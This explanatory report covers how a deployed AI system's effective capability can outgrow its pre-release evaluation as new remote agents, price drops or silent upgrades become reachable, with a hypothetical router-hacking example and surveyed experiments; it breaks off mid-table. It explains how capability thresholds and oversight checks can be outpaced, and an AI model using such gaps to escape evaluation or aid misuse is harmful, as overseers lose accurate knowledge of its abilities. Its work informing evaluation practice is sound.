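# Keeping AI capability evaluations current as new outside agents become available after deployment

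## How a released AI system comes to use agents it was never tested with

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers run these evaluations before release, mostly to find out whether a system has abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon. The results describe the system as it was on the day of the test. Some AI systems can now pass work over a network to AI agents run by other organisations, and the system's developer does not control when those agents appear, improve or disappear.

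In a hypothetical case, a company tests an assistant in January for its ability to find security flaws in software. The assistant does well when it has the source code and badly when it has only the machine code that runs on a device. The company concludes that the assistant is not capable enough to need stronger safeguards, and releases it. In April a security firm finishes an agent that turns machine code back into readable source code, and lists it in an agent registry, a searchable list of remote agents or tools. The assistant has permission to search that registry and a small budget. The same afternoon, a user asks it to look for flaws in a home router's software. It finds the new listing, pays for the conversion, and reads the result as well as it read source code in January. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds, have not changed since the test.

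The January result was correct at the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, makes the general point that a deployment may gain new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete.

### Model, harness, tool, agent

An AI system consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text or other data and produces an output, but it cannot search a registry or pay anyone on its own. The harness carries out such actions. It is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and access to other agents. When the model writes out a request for a search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) divides a single agent into a model, memory, design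 patterns (the structure of its reasoning loop), tools and guardrails. All of these except the model belong mainly to the harness.

An agent is a system that works in a loop: it plans a step, acts, looks at what happened and plans again. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft by Ericsson engineers for the body that writes internet standards, treats looking for help as one more action in this loop. When the agent judges that its present tools are not enough for the task, it queries a source of listings. It adds what comes back to the set it can use from then on, and no engineer has to be involved at that moment.

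A lookup may return a tool or a remote agent. A tool is a function that the agent calls, such as a calculator or a database query, and the calling agent does all the planning. A remote agent is an AI agent run by someone else that accepts tasks over a network, plans its own work, and returns results. Handing it a task, or part of one, is called delegation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a technical standard for tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is one for delegation between agents. The distinction is less clear in running systems because a remote agent will usually call tools of its own.

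The company in the example was checking its assistant against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Such tests depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get the best performance out of a system, for instance with better instructions, more attempts or a better harness. Without it, a low score may only reflect poor testing. But however hard the evaluators worked in January, they could not have tested the assistant with an agent that did not exist until April.

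The quantity to compare with a threshold is therefore the system's effective capability, meaning what it can do with a given set of weights, harness, reachable outside agents, permissions and budget. The January test held all five fixed, but by April the reachable outside agents had changed.

Thresholds of this kind appear in developers' own safety policies and in regulation. Independent experts drafted the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show developers of general-purpose AI models how they can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code commits only developers that choose to sign it, and its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones.

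### One delegation under A2A

Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the stable version was 1.0.1 by November. Under the protocol, a client requests a task and a remote agent performs it. In the router case, the assistant is the client.

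A released AI system begins by finding an agent card, the machine-readable file in which a remote agent's provider states its skills, address and access terms. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives three ways to get one. The client can fetch it from a fixed location on the provider's web domain, query a registry or catalogue, or use a card that somebody configured in advance. The fixed location helps only if the client already has the provider's domain name. An assistant looking for "something that can read machine code" needs to search by ability, and this is the weakest part of the present arrangements. A2A does not define a standard way to query a registry. Jimenez and colleagues found no standard anywhere for finding agents by capability alone, and the A2A Registry, a public directory, had no interface for software to search it. The same-day hire in the example therefore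 depends on a harness builder having already done the ordinary engineering work of connecting the assistant to a particular searchable registry.

How exposed a system is to new agents depends heavily on where it looks for them. Jimenez and colleagues describe five situations: a curated set of agents that ships with the application, company networks, known partners, consortia of organisations, and free-form search across the internet. A system with a curated set can reach a new agent once the provider adds it, while a system that searches the internet can reach one once anyone publishes it. An agent found in the first search may also refer the system to further agents, so that the number within reach grows during a task.

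Next the assistant has to choose an agent based on its card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference for the protocol, specifies that a card must include a name, a description, a version, a list of network addresses in order of preference, the types of input and output the agent accepts, and a list of skills. Each skill has a description and keywords, and may have example requests. The provider writes all of this. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for software builders, remarks that a client reads the skills list when deciding whether to send work, so the examples are closer to product copy than to documentation. Providers may sign a card cryptographically, which lets a client check that the card comes from the claimed provider and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the agent is any good.

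Before it can send anything, the client needs the type of credentials specified in the card, such as an access key. The client has to obtain these outside the A2A protocol, so an assistant that has no account at the security firm and no authority to open one can read the card but can't send the agent a request.

Once the assistant has credentials, it sends the remote agent a message, which can contain text, files and structured data. In this example, the message contains the router's software and an instruction to convert it. The remote agent may reply directly or, for longer work, open a task with its own identifier. The task starts as "submitted", becomes "working", and ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". It can also pause if the remote agent needs more information, such as which chip the router uses. The remote agent then sets the task to "input required", and the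 assistant answers within the same task. The task can also pause for missing authorisation, and the assistant can pass that request to its own user.

While a task runs, the client can follow its progress by asking at intervals, by holding a connection open for live updates, or by giving the remote agent an address to notify. Ghumare notes that, by default, an ordinary request does not return until the task has ended or paused, which works for a five-second answer but poorly for a twenty-minute job.

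The result arrives as one or more artifacts, the protocol's name for a task's output. Here, the artifact is a folder of readable source code. The harness puts the folder where the model can read it, and the assistant continues with the part of the job it could already do in January.

### What the hiring side cannot see

Neither the assistant nor the company behind it learned how the conversion worked during this exchange. A2A's designers intended this. The specification lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents cooperate on the basis of declared capabilities and the information they exchange, and need not share their reasoning, plans or tools. The client receives a card, a task identifier, the states that the task passes through and the output, but not the remote agent's model, tools, memory or prompts. Google Cloud's list of card fields has no entry for the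 underlying model, and the version entry is text that the provider fills in.

Opaque execution makes commercial sense because it lets two firms trade work without showing each other their methods. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the key architectural choice in the A2A protocol, appealing for work between organisations but making it harder to debug, verify and assign liability. The paper predicts that production use will need fuller records than the protocol guarantees.

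A remote agent can improve without notice, which makes it hard to keep an evaluation current. Suppose that in June the security firm moves its agent to a stronger model. The agent's name, address and skills list can all stay the same, and no new listing appears in the registry, but the next job the assistant sends comes back better done. Jimenez and colleagues observe that cards are static files, and that clients that have already found an agent are not notified when its capabilities change. Even if the provider updates the card, those clients have to fetch it again and compare it with the old version. Some directory designs give each entry an expiry date, which limits how old a listing can get, but a provider may renew an entry on time without recording that the agent's internals have changed completely.

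Opacity also hides the other agents that a remote agent calls. The specification allows for a remote agent to need authorisation before calling another agent, and for chains of tasks in which each task waits on the next. The security firm's agent may call a third firm's agent for help with an unusual chip. The assistant's developer could therefore list every agent the assistant contacts and still miss most of the organisations doing the work.

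### A changed environment

A released system can differ from the one evaluators tested for three other reasons. The developer may retrain it, changing its weights, and release a new version. The system may learn during use, so its weights change as it serves users. It may also build up memory or skills while its weights stay fixed, by storing notes and procedures that it reads in later sessions.

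In each of these the system has changed, whereas in the router case its environment has. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, defines the environment as everything external to the system, explicitly including other AI systems. The paper writes the system's internal state (weights, memories, earlier messages and so on) as *z* and the input it receives as *x*. The system's output is a draw from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). A frozen system is one whose *z* never changes, so the same input always yields the same distribution of outputs.

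In this notation, April's gain came from the inputs the assistant received after starting the router job. At the outset, *z* is the same in January and April. But a registry search that returned nothing useful in January returns a listing in April, and later a folder of source code arrives that no January test contained. If engineers replayed the January test with January's search results, they would get January's score, give or take chance. A check that the weights and harness match the tested version would also pass, so it would not reveal the gain.

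The assistant's connection to the registry is part of the system, because the developer built it into the harness, but the registry's contents are part of the environment. If the developer connects the assistant to a second registry, that changes the system, and the developer at least has a record of the change. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose supply of capabilities keeps growing, uses "harness" to mean that supply. Its deployment test still isolates the same effect, because the model's parameters and prompting stay fixed and only the set of available capabilities changes. A change in the environment can also combine with a change in the assistant's memory. For example, an assistant that saves a note on which remote agent did good work will probably choose faster next time.

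Much of the writing on evaluations that expire is about systems that learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and treats the evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the developer's next update. That is about right for a model that only answers questions from its own weights. But when an assistant has a registry connection and a budget, its evaluation can expire before the next update, because new outside agents can become available while its weights stay frozen. The assistant's January report had become a stale evaluation by the end of April, meaning that its conclusion no longer held because the conditions it assumed had changed. Many new listings would not have had this effect. For example, an agent that plans dinner menus could have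 joined the same registry on the same day without changing the finding about security flaws.

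## Why new agents can raise or lower what a system achieves

The menu planner left the January finding alone because the assistant's trouble was never with menus. A new agent matters when it can do something that the system was failing at, and when the system finds it and uses it sensibly. As a formula, the system's effective capability is

*E* = *f*(*W*, *H*, *A*, *P*, *B*)

where *W* stands for the weights, *H* for the harness, *A* for the set of reachable outside agents, *P* for permissions and *B* for the budget. *E* is the success rate on some defined kind of task, such as finding a flaw in a router. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a similar unit of assessment, made up of model, controller, memory, tools, credentials and environment. Budget deserves a letter of its own because a price cut can bring an agent within reach when nothing else has changed.

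Capability can change a lot while *W* barely changes. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for improving a model after its main training, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute. For example, Toolformer, a small model, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools with about 0.1% of the compute used for its main training. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken roughly 20 times as much compute to train. These techniques modify the system itself, whereas a new listing changes only *A*.

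### Best achievable and actual results

The formula is ambiguous because a system can use the same agents well or badly. A strategy is a complete way of doing a job, which specifies which agents to hire, what to hire them for, and when to work alone. Let *S*(*A*) be the set of strategies available to the system when it can reach the agents in *A*, and let *v*(*s*) be the success rate of strategy *s*. The best achievable result is the highest *v*(*s*) among the strategies in *S*(*A*). The actual result is *v*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the strategy the system follows.

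Suppose *A* grows to *A*′, which contains all the old agents and some new ones. Every strategy in *S*(*A*) is also in *S*(*A*′), because the system can ignore the new agents, so the best achievable result stays the same or rises. But the actual result can fall, because the attractive card of a new agent that does poor work can lead the system to switch from *s*₀ to a worse strategy.

This argument holds only if the old options survive and ignoring the new ones uses no resources. If a registry search shows only ten listings, a dozen poor agents can displace a good one from the results. A newcomer can also drive an older agent out of business, and reading extra cards uses some of the budget.

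Assessments of severe misuse focus on the best achievable result because a malicious user can work towards it. Someone who wants to break into routers can tell the assistant which agent to hire, forbid it to use a bad one, throw away failures and try again. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve AI developers' published policies, ties capability thresholds to severe risk, and one workable route to such a capability is enough to cause concern. An ordinary user hands over a job and accepts whatever result comes back, so that user is worse off if the assistant picks a bad agent one time in five.

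The best achievable result is also closer to what philosophers mean by capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) relays an account on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". But the best result is the harder of the two to measure. An evaluator who gets a 40% success rate has shown that 40% is achievable but has not ruled out 60%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities as a fundamental limit of present methods.

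### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates what a system could do in principle from what its surroundings allow. The distinction is based on affordances, which are the resources and openings in a system's surroundings through which it can affect the world, such as internet access. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from its present position.

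A chatbot in cold storage, for example, is absolutely capable of conversation, but not contextually or reachably capable of it until someone loads it. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it can browse the web, addition is a reachable capability because it can go to a calculator page and get the sum.

In the router case, working from recovered source code was among the assistant's absolute capabilities in January, because a hypothetical set of affordances could include a conversion agent. It wasn't reachable through such an agent, because none existed and the assistant could not create the security firm's product. The April listing made it a reachable capability, and the hire made it a contextual one. By definition, no new agent can change a system's absolute capabilities. This makes them a poor thing to compare with a threshold, because almost any system could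 do almost anything with a good enough hypothetical helper.

Reachable capabilities come closest to effective capability, but they only cover whether a behaviour is possible. People making threshold decisions often need to know how frequently a system succeeds and at what cost. The word "eventually" also sets no time limit. With enough time, an assistant might have written its own converter in January. The ability would then have been reachable all along, and the listing only made it quicker to use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts the idea of affordances and treats permissions separately, as a way to limit what a system can do with an affordance it must have. The formula separates *A* and *P* for the same reason.

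Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances. This works for a developer who wants to connect an assistant to the internet. But in April the security firm published a listing, probably without knowing that the assistant existed, so there was no proposal to audit.

### A four-stage task

Suppose finding a flaw in a router takes four stages: extracting the software from the manufacturer's update file, picking out the programs that handle network traffic, turning their machine code into readable source, and spotting the flaw. The assistant's success rates, invented for illustration, are 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. If every stage must succeed, and success at each is independent of the others, the assistant completes the whole job about 14.6% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9).

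If the security firm lists a conversion agent with a success rate of 0.9 and the assistant finds it on half of its jobs, the conversion stage's success rate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 and the total to 40.1%. If the new agent is instead an extraction agent with a success rate of 0.95, found equally often, the extraction stage rises only from 0.9 to 0.925 and the total to 15.0%. If the new extraction agent has a success rate of 0.3 and the assistant chooses it a fifth of the time, the stage falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and the total to 12.6%.

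| New agent | Actual result | Best achievable, with the better option always chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Good agent (0.9) at the weak stage, found half the time | 40.1% | 65.6% |
| Better agent (0.95) at a strong stage, found half the time | 15.0% | 15.4% |
| Poor agent (0.3) at a strong stage, chosen a fifth of the time | 12.6% | 14.6% |

The total is proportional to each stage's success rate, so the weak stage has most of the room for improvement. Even a perfect extraction agent could raise the total by only a ninth. The gap between 40.1% and 65.6% comes entirely from uptake, which is how well a system finds, chooses and uses newly available agents. An attacker can close that gap at once by naming the agent in the instructions. An attacker who can recognise a success can also do well from a low rate by trying repeatedly. At the original 14.6%, ten independent attempts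 give a 79% chance of at least one success.

Real stages are rarely independent. Some routers are difficult at every stage, so failures fall on the same jobs and the total is higher than the product of the averages. With the same four averages, the original total could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and the total with the conversion agent anywhere from 25% to 55%. The agent therefore raises the total however the stages are correlated, as long as the other three averages stay the same.

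They may not hold, because one agent's output is the next stage's input. Suppose the conversion agent produces source code in a confusing style, and the assistant spots flaws in it only 50% of the time instead of 90%. The total then falls from 40.1% to 25.5%. At a rate of 20%, the gain would vanish. Evaluators can avoid assuming independence by measuring each stage only on jobs where the earlier stages succeeded, because multiplying those conditional rates gives the exact total. But a rate measured with the old conversion agent may not apply to the new one.

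### Prices, silent upgrades and combinations

An agent already in the registry can also become usable because its price falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report an estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI and is based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the cost fell to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

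If a conversion agent charged $26 a job in January and its price followed the Epoch AI trend, a year later it would charge $2, and the assistant could hire it with the same $2 budget it had in January. Prices may fall faster for the abilities that matter most to an evaluation, because abilities near a threshold will often be recent. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given performance level drops 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, and 32% a quarter two years later. At the early rate, the $26 job would cost about $1 after nine months.

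These are the costs of answering benchmark questions, and an agent's price also has to cover its tools, failed attempts and owner's profit. The rate at which costs fall also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate with a much wider gap between two mathematics tests, where costs fell 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year. A general figure such as 13-fold is therefore a reason to check actual prices rather than rely on the figure itself.

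A silent upgrade, like the security firm's move to a stronger model in June, can have as large an effect as a new listing. If the assistant sends half its conversions to an agent whose success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.9, its total goes from 18.2% to 40.1% at the next job. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) describes a supply of models that grows and changes as developers train new models and keep adapting existing ones.

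Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes Fugu, a commercial family of language models trained to pass work to a pool of other companies' models. Customers call Fugu as if it were a single model, and Sakana AI can add newly released models to the pool without changing how customers call it. A system that delegates to Fugu can therefore gain from a model launch that the system's own developer never considered.

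The effect of any one agent is hard to judge because it depends on which other agents it is combined with. If the router example had two weak stages, with success rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the job would succeed 3.2% of the time. An agent that raises either weak stage to 0.9, used on every job, would increase the job's success rate to 14.6%, a gain of 11 percentage points. Using both agents would increase it to 65.6%, a gain of 62 points. An evaluator who tried each new agent separately would see only the 11-point gains and miss the much larger gain from using both. Models that each pass a safety assessment can do more together, which is the general concern of *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026).

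### The patchwork argument

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. None of the agents would be generally intelligent, but their combined skills would let the network perform any task humans routinely perform, which is how the paper defines AGI.

The argument starts from the uneven ability of AI models. A model can reason at PhD level on one problem and fail at an easy one, and the software that builders wrap around it to improve it in one domain tends to make it worse in others. A top model also costs more than most tasks justify, so cheaper specialists find customers. Protocols such as MCP and A2A let agents find these specialists and send them work. For instance, an agent that can't produce a financial report on its own could get filings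 from one agent, figures from another and a trend analysis from a third, then write up the result. With enough such arrangements, the network could cover the whole range of human tasks before any single agent did.

Tomašev and colleagues say that if connecting agents stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general capability will be delayed. If standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. General capability might emerge gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if somebody introduces a much better orchestrator (a program that splits up tasks and assigns the parts). There might be no clear moment when it arrives. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.

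Models do have complementary skills, but the benefit of combining them varies widely between tests. On a test of scientific reasoning, *SciOrch* (2026) found that the best single model got 42% right, while at least one of three models was right on 74% of the questions. On business questions, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that taking the best of three models each time added only 4.5 points to the best single score of 88.4%. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of agents as a route to AGI, emphasises that no model leads on every benchmark, but a lead on a benchmark can be small. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, with one general model given different instructions. These groups' gains often come from working in parallel.

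A method that selects one answer from a pool of models, whether by routing, voting or escalating from a cheap model to an expensive one, cannot be right when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong, so the method's accuracy can be at most 1 − β. If models failed independently, β would shrink towards zero as the pool grew, but all 67 models in Chen's largest pool missed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test, more than twice the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models.

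Getting close to the best possible score is even harder. In a pool of 15 models, the best single model scored 92.3% on a mix of tests, while a router that always made the best choice would have scored 96.7%. None of the four routers Chen tried closed more than about a tenth of that gap. One of them, a language model that was told each candidate's strengths, picked the same model every time.

Discussion does not reliably solve the problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models debate 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, at least one member was right on 47.5% of questions, but the best member scored 29% and the team scored 28%. Telling the team which member was likely to know best raised its score to 36%, which was above the best member's score but still well below 47.5%. In a separate set of ranking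 exercises, the transcripts showed teams compromising with their expert when they should have deferred.

These results count against the patchwork argument when agents are simply put in contact, but they are weaker evidence against it when a network has a good orchestrator. Sakana AI trained its orchestrator, Fugu, on records of which model succeeded at which problem, and then on long coding jobs in which it could switch models between turns. Fugu outscored the publicly accessible single models on a range of tests. Chen's routers had to choose a model from the question alone, which may explain much of the difference between their results and Fugu's.

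Chen's limit also doesn't apply to division of labour. It covers methods that select one model's complete answer, whereas the router job succeeds because different agents do different stages. Together, two agents can finish jobs that neither could finish alone. How much splitting the work helps depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) held tools, instructions and total compute equal and compared multiple agents with a single agent. The results ranged from an 80.8% improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily, to a 70.0% decline on planning, where each step depends on the last. Extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Some of that loss came from splitting a fixed amount of compute, so it may be smaller with a remote agent, which usually has its own compute.

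A system can cross a capability threshold without reaching general intelligence. If a dangerous task divides into stages and the system is good at all but one, it only needs another agent that can do the remaining stage. Specialist agents do have less to add as general models improve, and nobody has shown that a network of less capable agents reached general intelligence before a single system did.

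## What experiments show about adding agents and tools

Most experiments on adding agents and tools measure what a system actually achieves, not the best it could achieve. Researchers keep a model's weights fixed, change which agents and tools it can use, and count the tasks it completes.

Adding agents or tools helps most when they supply something the system lacks. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) tested language models on questions that depend on information newer than their training data. Without lookup tools, the models got 0–6% right. A single agent that could use such tools directly often got 70–100%. The results are much less clear when a system already has a way to do the job and is only given more options.

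### A growing pool and a fixed model

The closest experiment to the router case is *EvoHarnessBench*, which researchers at Salesforce and two American universities released in September 2026. It reuses 802 tasks from two older test sets, one of office work (such as scheduling meetings and handling customer cases) and one of varied jobs done with specialist software. A program checks the outcome of each task, for instance by inspecting a database record or a file. The pool of capabilities has 520 tools, 42 skills (written procedures that a system can look up) and 62 specialist agents.

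The researchers ranked these items by how many tasks need them and released them in three to six stages, with the most commonly needed first. They did this separately for each type of capability and area of work, which gave 17 streams. Each task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available. At every stage, a copy of the system with the same weights and prompts, and no memory of earlier stages, attempts all the tasks released so far. In the agent streams, a lead agent has no tools of its own and has to pass all the work to specialists.

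For comparison, the researchers also ran each task with only the tools, skills or agents it needs. The table shows the percentage of tasks that systems built on OpenAI's GPT-5 completed. The figures after ± are standard deviations, which measure how much the results varied. Each row uses a different selection of tasks, so only figures in the same row and task set are comparable.

| Type of capability | Office tasks, needed items only | Office tasks, full pool | Software tasks, needed items only | Software tasks, full pool |
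|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0 ± 0.6 | 30.2 ± 0.8 | 11.6 ± 1.5 | 12.2 ± 0.7 |
| Skills | 18.9 ± 1.1 | 18.9 ± 0.6 | 7.4 ± 2.1 | 8.3 ± 0.7 |
| Agents | 6.5 ± 1.8 | 8.8 ± 4.5 | 5.3 ± 3.0 | 4.2 ± 2.0 |

Only the 4.2-point gain from the full pool of tools on office tasks is clearly larger than the variation. With the full pool of agents, the success rate rose by 2.3 points on office tasks and fell by 1.1 points on software tasks. If the two conditions vary independently, these differences have standard deviations of about 4.8 points (√(1.8² + 4.5²)) and 3.6 points, so the success rates don't show whether the full pool of agents helped or hurt. Partial-credit scores give a slightly stronger hint of a gain on office tasks, where the average rose from 36.3 to 42.9, an increase of about twice the combined variation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did slightly worse with the full pool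 of agents on both task sets, again by less than the variation.

The gain from tools is surprising because the source benchmark's labels mark the extra tools as unnecessary. The researchers attribute the gain to agents having more ways to act, which helps only if the agents search and try more. Token use (the amount of text the model read and wrote) rose from 27.2 million to 75.8 million on the office tasks. A system with a tight token limit might not have achieved the same gain.

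Two features of the design limit what these results show about new agents. First, the specialists only regroup existing tools, so they add no ability that the tools lacked. For example, one specialist might hold every tool that acts on customer records. Second, no task enters before the capabilities it needs, so the runs can't be used to measure how much success rises when a missing ability arrives, as one did for the router assistant in April.

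### Losses on work the system could already do

*EvoHarnessBench* also measured whether a system keeps its earlier successes as the pool grows. If *P*(*t*, *i*) is the success rate at stage *t* on the group of tasks that entered at stage *i*, *n*(*i*) is the number of tasks in that group, and *T* is the final stage, the average change is

Σ *n*(*i*) × [*P*(*T*, *i*) − *P*(*i*, *i*)] / Σ *n*(*i*),

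with the sum running over every group except the last. A negative value means that the system became worse at old tasks, although everything it needed for them was still available. The researchers call this harness-induced forgetting.

The paper initially reports losses of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for agents. Its closing comparison gives maximum losses of 5.3%, 4.0% and 34.7%, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets. The figures for agents must be relative to the earlier success rate, because the 34.7% loss occurred on software tasks, of which the system completed only about 5%. That is about three of 63 tasks, so losing a third of them means losing about one task. A decline is plausible, but the percentages make it sound much more alarming than the counts do.

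The records of which specialists did the work suggest how these losses happen. On office tasks, the set of specialists that the lead agent used changed by 13% for tasks it still completed and by 25% for tasks it no longer completed. The losses more often came from the lead agent no longer calling a specialist that had been part of its earlier success than from irrelevant newcomers drawing work away.

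Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) describes a related problem called tool-space interference, in which tools or agents that are reasonable on their own make a system less effective together. In one example, a team of agents can already reach GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through a web browser and the command line. Adding an MCP server (a program that offers tools over the Model Context Protocol) creates a third route, and the team has to choose a route at every step. The routes can also end up on different versions of the code, because switching versions in the browser does not switch them on the command line.

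Microsoft surveyed 1,470 working MCP servers from two public registries to see how common the conditions for interference are. It found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, and 32 servers with a tool called "search". One tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens per call, more than GPT-5 can process at once. Microsoft also used a language model to check 5,983 results that servers had returned without an error flag, and the model classified 3,536 as errors.

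The survey did not measure how many jobs fail as a result. Microsoft cites earlier findings that large tool sets lower some models' performance by up to 85%, and OpenAI's advice to offer a model fewer than 20 functions at a time. The office result in *EvoHarnessBench*, where GPT-5 did better with the full catalogue, shows that this advice does not always hold. Microsoft expected models to improve at handling large tool sets with each generation.

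A lower score after new agents become available is therefore not evidence that the system has become safer, because a user may still be able to direct it to the old route.

### Changing the tools but not what they can do

New tools can also replace old ones without adding any ability. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Δτ-Bench* with 1,588 tasks across 42 areas of work. They created six successive versions of a large tool catalogue by renaming, splitting, or merging tools. Sometimes the old tool stayed beside its replacement, and sometimes it disappeared. They also made some descriptions incomplete or out of date. An automatic check rejected any version in which an original capability was no longer reachable.

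This design means that Δτ-Bench tests how well a system finds and uses what is available in each version, not capability growth. Every task can be completed in every version, so a perfect system would score the same throughout.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's Codex coding-agent harness, had the best result, at 42.3%. Qiao and colleagues worked out the most efficient sequence of tools for each task and compared it with the tools the system retrieved. Codex found 90% of the tools in that sequence (its recall), but only 20% of the tools it retrieved belonged to the sequence (its precision). The precision is low partly because the scoring counts an older tool as wrong even if it would have done the job. Even so, on the tasks the system completed, the most efficient sequence was on average only 64% as long as the one it used.

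In further runs with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, success rose as the researchers removed irrelevant tools, and was highest when only relevant, current ones were left. Also providing the correct order in which to use them made no further difference. The model's difficulty was therefore in choosing the right tools from among many and operating them correctly, rather than in planning.

In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the capabilities themselves. Starting from a simulated online shop with 51 tools, they generated 50 histories in which the shop first gained new functions, then gained shortcuts between existing ones, and finally lost some. They measured the share of a task's steps that the agent completed. GPT-5 scored 0.56 in the original shop, 0.65 after the additions, 0.77 after the shortcuts and 0.45 after the removals. Qwen3-235B rose from 0.59 to 0.63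 after the additions, then fell to 0.46 after the shortcuts and 0.36 after the removals. Three of the five models improved after the additions, and four ended below their starting point after the removals.

Li and colleagues treat these differences as estimates of how each change affects an agent. But they generated new tasks for every version of the shop, so some of GPT-5's apparent improvement could come from easier tasks. After the removals, GPT-5 kept retrying tools that no longer worked, a behaviour that scores alone would not show. This was largely why it made an average of 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 in the original shop.

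In both experiments, past experience sometimes made agents perform worse. In the simulated shop, giving agents a record of their work in an earlier version usually reduced their tool calls, but often reduced their success too. In the third version of the Δτ-Bench catalogue, two methods that build up written skills scored zero on tasks whose best route had just become longer, while the same model without saved skills scored 11%. A system that remembers which agents worked well before may therefore be slower to benefit from a better one.

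### Consulting a stronger model

Direct tests of one model getting help from another usually pair a cheap model with a stronger one. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool for pairing models this way. The cheaper model does the work and decides when to consult the stronger one, the advisor, which reads the work so far and returns a short plan or correction. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The test has 1,266 questions, so chance could account for only a few points of that gain.

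Sonnet 4.6, a larger executor, gained much less, improving by 2.7 points on a test of repairing software in nine programming languages. Even that gain is hard to attribute to the advisor, because the two runs used different instructions and only the run without an advisor used extended reasoning.

The available advisors have since changed. An earlier copy of Anthropic's documentation recommends Claude Fable 5.1 for the largest improvement in quality, and a later copy, *Advisor tool*, recommends Fable 5.2. The example code in both uses Sonnet 5 as the executor, so a developer could give a frozen Sonnet 5 a newer advisor by editing one line of the harness.

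In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) separated access to an advisor from the decision to use it. The executor was Google's Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro with a lot. The researchers kept both models' weights fixed and varied what decided when to ask for advice. In one condition, a small controller made this decision. It had learned from practice tasks when advice tended to help, and it used only simple signals, such as how far the work had progressed and whether an error had appeared. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on tests of software repair (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and customer service (τ²-bench).

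| When the executor received advice | Software repair | Command line | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
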